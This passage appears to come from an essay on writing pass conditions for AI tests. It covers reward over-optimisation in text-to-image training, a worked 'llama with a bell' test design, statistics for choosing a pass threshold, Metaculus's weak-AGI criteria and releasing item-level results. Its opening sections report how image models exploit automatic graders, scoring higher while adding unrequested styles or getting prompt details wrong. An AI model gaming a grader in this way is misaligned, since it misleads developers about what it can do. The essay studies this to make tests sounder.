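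Stopping training early, before the scores diverge, avoids the worst of this. But *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it does not remove the cause. Flow-GRPO's results support this argument, because with a suitable penalty the model reached the full reward and kept its quality, which stopping early would not have achieved.

Scoring each requirement separately also makes exploitation easier to see. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture from a model trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPSv2. The picture has a high overall score, but grading it on separate criteria shows that it gets details of the prompt wrong despite looking attractive. This is only one example, and the paper uses it to recommend its own itemised grader.

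### An unrequested sunset

An itemised list also misses some habits, because nobody wrote an item about them. Li and colleagues tested for this deliberately, using a vision-language model as a critic. If the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three, the critic writes a fuller prompt, such as a family of four brown monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. The image model then learns to draw from the short prompt what it would have drawn from the long one. It may learn to draw the right number of monkeys, but it may also learn to add a log and a sunset that weren't in the short prompt.

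Li and colleagues' method, Hindsight Twins, fills in the critic's fuller prompt twice, once with "four" and once with "three", and trains on the difference. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so they mostly cancel out. An earlier kind of method compares the fuller prompt with a short description of the mistake ("three brown monkeys"), so the log and the sunset don't cancel out.

To see what each method passes on, they told the critic to put the same style into every rewritten prompt. This hardly changed which errors it found. After training, a separate model answered a question about each test picture, such as whether warm, golden sunset light lit the scene. Each cell gives the GenEval 2 score, followed by how often the pictures had the style:

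| Image model and added style | Before training | Earlier method | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sunset light | 19.6 (2.2%) | 16.0 (99.6%) | 30.2 (2.4%) |
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset light | 31.8 (1.4%) | 37.6 (98.6%) | 49.3 (1.2%) |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage film | 23.5 (3.8%) | 28.5 (94.2%) | 24.4 (2.7%) |

Stable Diffusion's score fell, so a developer would have noticed a problem. Qwen-Image's score rose by almost six points, even though nearly every picture had a sunset added. In the FLUX.2-klein row, a developer choosing by score alone would pick the model that makes almost everything look like an old photograph.

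A probe like this finds only the habits that somebody thinks to ask about. Li and colleagues also asked about plain backgrounds, which appeared in 62% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. The earlier method reduced that to 50% under the ordinary critic. Hindsight Twins increased it to 76%. Li and colleagues present the increase as keeping backgrounds clean, but no prompt requested it. Showing people pictures from before and after training and asking them to describe any difference might reveal habits that nobody thought to ask about.

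### When training teaches the ability

People who train on tests can reasonably argue that if a model can pass a test reliably only by having the ability, training it to pass will teach it the ability. Flow-GRPO's results support this. Its model trained on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 64% to 90%, which it could not have achieved by memorizing particular scenes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, help explain why results vary so much. They separate a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. For example, an image grader that is always slightly wrong may be safer to train on than one that is usually accurate but wildly overrates a few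 strange pictures, because training will tend to find those pictures.

A model's score on the prompts it trained on can't show whether it gained the intended ability, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, starting with unseen prompts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 once on GenEval 2's own 800 prompts and once on 800 new prompts from the same templates. Its benchmark score rose from 31.8 to 48.8 in the first experiment and to 49.0 in the second, so training on the exact test prompts gave no visible advantage. That is evidence against memorization, but a model can also learn a skill that works only on prompts of this form. One comparison method raised Stable Diffusion's score on GenEval, which uses similar templates, from 67.3 to 72.1, while its score on the more varied prompts of OneIG-Bench fell from 73.1 to 72.6.

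Hindsight Twins did better on this check. The next table gives the scores before and after training. The two graders for GenEval 2 are vision-language models from different families, and they answer the same questions about prompts held back from training:

| Grader | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2, official grader | 33.9 → 44.7 | 19.6 → 30.7 | 23.5 → 25.4 |
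| GenEval 2, second grader | 50.4 → 59.2 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 |
| GenEval, object detector | 73.9 → 77.3 | 67.3 → 74.1 | 76.4 → 77.5 |
| OneIG-Bench | 82.9 → 84.1 | 73.1 → 76.1 | 79.1 → 80.0 |

The two graders differ by about 15 points on the same pictures, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many are correct. But they measure fairly similar improvements. The official grader belongs to the same family as the critic used in training, which makes the second grader's similar result more valuable. Both graders could still make the same mistake, such as passing a picture of five sheep as a picture of four. The object detector works differently and is less likely to make the same mistakes, so the smaller gains it measures are useful support for the improvement.

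Repeated training runs also matter. Li and colleagues trained each model with Hindsight Twins three or four times from different random starting points. FLUX.2-klein's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so its average gain of 1.9 could easily be chance. After twice as many rounds, the gain was 7.9 points, which is much harder to explain by chance. The earlier method's scores varied even more on this model, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, enough for a single lucky run to reverse the ranking.

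Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, also removed test prompts from training and had a separate vision-language model compare pictures in random order. For GenEval, though, they trained a different model for each task, so good results on position and on colour don't show that any one model can do both.

All the scores in these comparisons come from programs or models, so human ratings would add the most. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using several complementary measures and human labels for search engines, which developers also tune to automatic graders. For image models, raters should also note anything odd that nobody requested, and they should see several pictures per prompt because a single picture can't show a collapse in variety.

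Harder combinations of familiar elements show how far a trained ability extends. Flow-GRPO trained a model to draw two, three or four objects, and the model reached 95% on GenEval's counting task. When asked for five or six objects, it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 13% before training. Training had improved its counting beyond the numbers it was trained on, but the model still failed too often to support a claim that it can count to six. On T2I-CompBench++, a broader test with different objects and relations, its score for placing objects correctly in two dimensions rose from 0.29 to 0.54. Its score for textures, which were not part of the training, fell from 0.73 to 0.72.

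## Writing the pass condition

A pass condition combines many decisions, and some of them depend on others. Nobody can choose a grader, for example, before deciding what the grader has to notice. Working in this order avoids most of the backtracking:

1. State the ability in one sentence and describe a system that lacks it. The main choice is how broad a claim to test. Bean and colleagues suggest also writing down what the ability is not, and give the example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".
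2. Fix the readings. Either reword the prompt until only one is left, or list the readings that count.
3. List what an output must contain and what it must not contain. Anything on neither list is allowed.
4. Collect borderline examples and rule on each. Real outputs are better than invented ones, which tend to be too tidy.
5. Set the number of tries, the permitted help and the threshold. They depend on whether the claim is that a system can do the task at all or that it does so reliably.
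6. Name the grader, and decide what the grader may know when judging.
7. Try out the test on systems that should fail and on work that should pass. If either gives the wrong result, go back to the second step.
8. Say who settles disputes, and what happens if somebody finds a fault in the condition after testing has begun.
9. Decide which individual outputs to publish, and when.

People who disagree about whether a system has an ability should agree on the pass condition before anybody sees an output. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues similarly recommend that rival camps in a scientific dispute agree beforehand on a test and on how its results would change their confidence. Otherwise, forecasters who turn out to be wrong can say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually.

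### The llama test from start to finish

The bet's llama prompt was for a digital art picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on its tail. A test writer could define the ability being tested as attaching an object to whichever part of a figure is named in the prompt, even if such objects don't usually go there. A model without this ability draws the child, the llama and the bell, but puts the bell where bells usually hang, probably on the neck.

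This description shows that one prompt isn't enough. The test needs prompts with the bell in unusual places, to catch a model that always puts it on the neck, and prompts with the bell on the neck, to catch a model that has learned to put bells on tails. The words "digital art" can be removed because they fit almost anything an image generator produces.

The new wording is "A child rides a llama through a desert. The only bell in the picture hangs from the llama's tail." A bell counts as hanging from the tail if it is attached to the tail itself, directly or by a cord, anywhere beyond the point where the tail leaves the body. The picture must show one llama, one child on its back, a desert and the bell in its place. It must not show a second bell, llama or rider. The rulings cover cases that the definition leaves uncomfortable:

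| Picture | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bell touches only the rump | fail | the tail doesn't hold it |
| The bell rests against the rump, but its ribbon goes round the tail | pass | the tail holds it |
| The bell floats just below the tail | fail | nothing connects them |
| The child's leg hides the tail and the bell | fail | nobody can check the bell |
| One bell hangs from the tail and another from the neck | fail | the prompt allows only one bell |
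| The child has six fingers | pass | the test isn't about hands |

Llamas have short tails, so the rump will cause trouble in many pictures, and animals with longer tails are easier to judge. The single prompt therefore becomes 20, made from five animals and four places for the bell. Each cell names the rider:

| Animal | Bell on the animal's tail | On its neck | On one of its ears | On the rider's wrist |
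|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | nun | astronaut | knight | chef |
| Camel | astronaut | knight | chef | child |
| Donkey | knight | chef | child | nun |
| Horse | chef | child | nun | astronaut |
| Elephant | child | nun | astronaut | knight |

The table leaves out the prompt for a child on a llama with a bell on its tail because it has been public since 2022. A real test would need different animals and riders from those in the table, because a published table is no longer fresh. "Chef" could cause the same arguments as "farmer" did, so the prompts should mention a tall white hat.

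The model gets one try per prompt, and nobody chooses among its pictures. The tester submits the prompts unchanged. If a commercial product rewrites prompts and the tester can't turn this off, a pass is evidence about the whole product.

Three people judge each picture. As in Surge's exercise, they describe it before they see the prompt. People often leave out details they have noticed, so the raters then answer two open questions: how many bells there are, and what each one hangs from. They read the prompt and the rulings only after answering, and then give a verdict. A picture passes if at least two of the three accept it, unless two of them gave the wrong place for the bell before they saw the prompt. After a few pictures the raters will start looking for bells, so each of them should see only a few of the 20, mixed with unrelated pictures.

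For the trial with incapable systems, the tester gives the same image model the words of each prompt in alphabetical order. Few of those pictures should pass. For the trial with correct work, someone pastes bells into 20 existing pictures, and the raters should accept nearly all of them. Bean and colleagues also recommend separately testing the other skills a task needs. Here the tester would ask for a bell, and for each animal and rider, in separate prompts. If the model can't draw a bell, the tester can't learn from its failures where it would have put one.

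A named person with no stake in the result settles disputes, without knowing which model drew the picture. If the rulings are wrong, the tester corrects them and runs 20 new prompts. Scoring the old pictures again under new rules would take less work, but by then everybody knows which rules would help which model.

### Why 16 out of 20

The model passes if at least 16 of its 20 pictures are right. If each picture has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

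chance of passing = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), added up for k = 16 to 20

| Correct pictures required | Model right 50% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.8% | 61% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 18 | 0.02% | 3.5% | 21% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% |

With a threshold of 16, a model that is right half the time has a 0.6% chance of passing, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. The second model is about 160 times as likely to pass, so a pass is strong evidence for the better model if those are the only two possibilities. A threshold of 14 would pass too many mediocre models, and a threshold of 18 would fail a third of the good ones. The test is much worse at distinguishing a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, and fixing that would require more pictures, whatever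 the threshold.

A score of exactly 16 also leaves the model's true success rate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, and a report should include it. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Grading errors change these figures. Suppose the raters wrongly reject 7% of correct pictures and never accept a wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time then passes the test 78% of the time instead of 96%.

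The formula's main assumption, that the pictures are independent, is doubtful. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that AI models' errors aren't random noise, because rephrasing a question or changing its format can shift a model's performance systematically. They add that a benchmark usually contains one handmade phrasing of each question. In the llama test, all 20 prompts share a sentence pattern. A model that handles every prompt in half of all possible patterns, and none in the other half, is right only half the time on average, but it has a 50% chance of passing the test. Spreading four patterns evenly over the table would remove most of this risk.

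Some dependence helps the test. Five of the 20 prompts require a tail, so a model that can never hang a bell from a tail but gets everything else right scores 15, or 75%, and always fails. The formula gives it a 41% chance of passing. A model that can't draw elephants loses only four prompts and can still pass if it makes no other mistake. The test should be stricter with the first model because it is about placing the bell.

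### What a clairvoyant would have to ask

Decision analysts check a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no judgment. The definition is good enough if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what anybody meant. Forecasters use the same check, which Tetlock (2015) calls the clairvoyance test in *Edge Master Class 2015*.

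"Will Waymo expand to London?" fails the clairvoyant test, as *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, explains. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could issue a press release, get a testing permit or carry a paying passenger, and these might happen months apart. A clairvoyant who knew all three dates would still have to ask which one counts.

This test is awkward to apply to generated pictures. With a real llama, there is a fact about what holds the bell, even if nobody can see the string. A generated picture has no llama behind it, so the pixels are all there is to know. When the bell overlaps both the tail and the rump, a clairvoyant who knows the colour of every pixel still can't say what the bell hangs from. A definition can make such cases rarer but can't eliminate them. The clairvoyant does know how three particular raters will answer the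 question, so a condition that relies on their answers passes the test.

Tetlock describes the same method in political forecasting, where the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec proposed it. The organisers ask forecasters whether a panel of experts will judge that Russia has become "more aggressive", instead of defining the phrase themselves. Almost any vague question can pass the clairvoyance test this way. But the vagueness remains, because forecasters now have to guess how the panel will interpret the phrase.

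A question can also pass the test and still be of little use. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Anybody can look up Spanish bond yields, but knowing them helps little in judging whether the eurozone will survive. He recommends clusters of small, exact questions that each help a little to answer the big one. The 20 prompts with bells are such a cluster, because each picture is only a little evidence of whether a model can put things where it is told.

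### Rules or a trusted judge

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Lawmakers who set a speed limit decide what is reasonable once, in advance, while a court applying the standard decides afterwards for each driver. Rules are therefore worth the drafting effort when the same situation comes up often, and they let drivers know beforehand what they may do. Standards are better for rare and varied situations, where most rules would never apply and the rest might fit badly.

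The same reasoning applies to AI tests. A benchmark that will grade thousands of pictures from competing companies needs rules. For a single bet between two people, a judge they both trust is enough, as Gwern was for Alexander and Vitor. A judge can also reject an output that follows every rule but is obviously wrong.

But people with money or a reputation at stake often don't trust the judge. On the play-money betting site Manifold, the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve as yes if "industry experts" agreed that this had happened. One commenter wanted to bet but rejected the terms, saying that industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition. Another bet on no because of two specific requirements, a video game and a "unified system". Both come from a Metaculus question that the market's description mentions, not from the market's own rule.

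Most tests work best with a mixture of rules and judgment. Rules cover the cases the writer can foresee, a judge handles the rest, and those decisions become rulings for the next round. The judge also needs limits. In the llama test, the judge can interpret "hangs from" but can't decide that 15 correct pictures are enough.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The Metaculus question is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known, and it shows how a detailed condition holds up over the years. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person can do easily:

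| Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | the contest no longer exists |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to | a system may pass by using word statistics |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | outsiders can't inspect the training data |
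| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | few, since the rooms and hours can be counted |

The system must also be "unified", meaning it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a maths problem or name objects while it plays a game. Its developers can demonstrate all this or make a "confident credible statement" that it is possible. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

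The Loebner clause is the hardest to apply. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a LessWrong post, reconstructs its rules from archived web pages. In the 2018 final, each of four judges questioned every chatbot alongside a human for 25 minutes. A chatbot that fooled half the judges would win silver. The contest ended after 2019, when it used a very different format without judges. The post couldn't establish how much the judges knew about the human participants, which greatly affects the difficulty.

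The post also notes that even a perfect chatbot would sometimes lose. If judges can't tell it from a person, each has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, so the chatbot fools at least two of four judges 69% of the time and loses the other 31%. Someone applying the clause therefore has to decide how many contests a system must win to pass "reliably", which the question doesn't specify.

Metaculus's administrators later filled one gap by ruling that the clause means an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The ruling is sensible, but it came after people had begun to forecast. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened two years after the last contest, attracted five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous".

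Using the prize as the condition also meant accepting its faults. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had argued after the first contest that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Similarly, OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistics from large collections of text did far better than anticipated on Winograd questions, which were supposed to be impossible to answer that way. Anyone who uses somebody else's test should copy its format into the condition and check it again. A later Metaculus question does part of this by defining a Turing test in its own text.

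The "unified" clause is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one task. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, a comment on a forum post, argues that it doesn't exclude enough. Somebody could train an existing language model further on SAT maths, Winograd questions and the game. One network could then do all of these tasks and talk about its work, but it might be no more general than before, and perhaps worse at other tasks. This objection seems right about the wording, although the model would still have to pass the Turing test, in which judges can ask about anything.

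A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, is about a more demanding Metaculus question. Its price implied a 76% chance that the market's author won't consider the system that meets the criteria to be AGI. With so few bets, this is little more than a couple of people's opinion. But test writers could use the same idea by asking colleagues, before running a test, how likely a system is to pass without convincing them that it has the intended ability, and what that system would look like.

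### Strict wording and secret prompts

Any rule in a pass condition can reject good work, just as the hidden tests rejected correct code over a function's name. In the llama test, a pedantic rater could fail a picture with the bell braided into the tail hair because the bell doesn't hang. Before adding a rule, the writer should ask whether a user who wanted the picture would mind if the model broke that rule. Raters also need a way to report a picture that fails under the rules but fits the intent of the prompt. The tester can count these reports as suspected false failures without changing the score.

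Deciding whether to publish the prompts is harder, because outsiders need them to check for ambiguity and unfair grading, but developers can train on them once they are public. Metaculus tried to address this by limiting the number of SAT exams allowed in a system's training data, but only the developer could confirm that the system met the limit.

The writer of the llama test can avoid much of the problem by publishing in two stages. Before the test, the writer publishes the definition, the rulings, the threshold, a few practice prompts and a cryptographic hash of the 20 real prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. After the test, the writer publishes the real prompts, and anybody can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones. The next test uses new prompts.

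Developers can still train on other prompts from the same template, as in the GenEval 2 experiments. The writer can limit how much this helps by keeping some places for the bell and some sentence patterns out of the practice prompts.

### Publishing every output

There is a strong case for releasing everything once the test is over: each prompt, the exact settings, the picture, the raters' descriptions and the verdict. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues this should be the default, because many faults don't show up in an average. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

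Their most striking example comes from bAbI, an older set of reading exercises. One part tests simple deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 of these items by which models got them right. If the items measured deduction, the groups should not have depended on the animal in the answer, but they did. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' results therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which an average score would not have shown. Some models may have answered "wolf" because people generally think of wolves as frightening.

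Individual results can also reveal bad items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calculates the correlation between success on each item and the score on all the others. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, one item had a correlation of 0.84 across 66 models, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones didn't. Others had correlations near or below zero. When strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the stored answer may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. The calculation needs results from many models, so it wouldn't work for a llama test with three or four, but someone can look at the pictures that failed instead.

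One objection to releasing test items is that it makes contamination worse. The paper replies that developers can use published items to filter their training data, and that testers can delay the release, restrict access to verified people or hold some items back. Filtering helps only with developers who want to avoid contamination. Delay is the more convincing answer, and it has little downside for a test that uses new prompts every time.

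Releasing outputs also takes work, although less than it might seem, because nobody has to run the model again. Most of the effort goes into checking and converting files, which can be a lot of work for a large benchmark. The llama test produces only 20 pictures and 60 short descriptions per model. A reader could go through them in half an hour and see, for example, whether a model that scored 16 lost all four points on tails.
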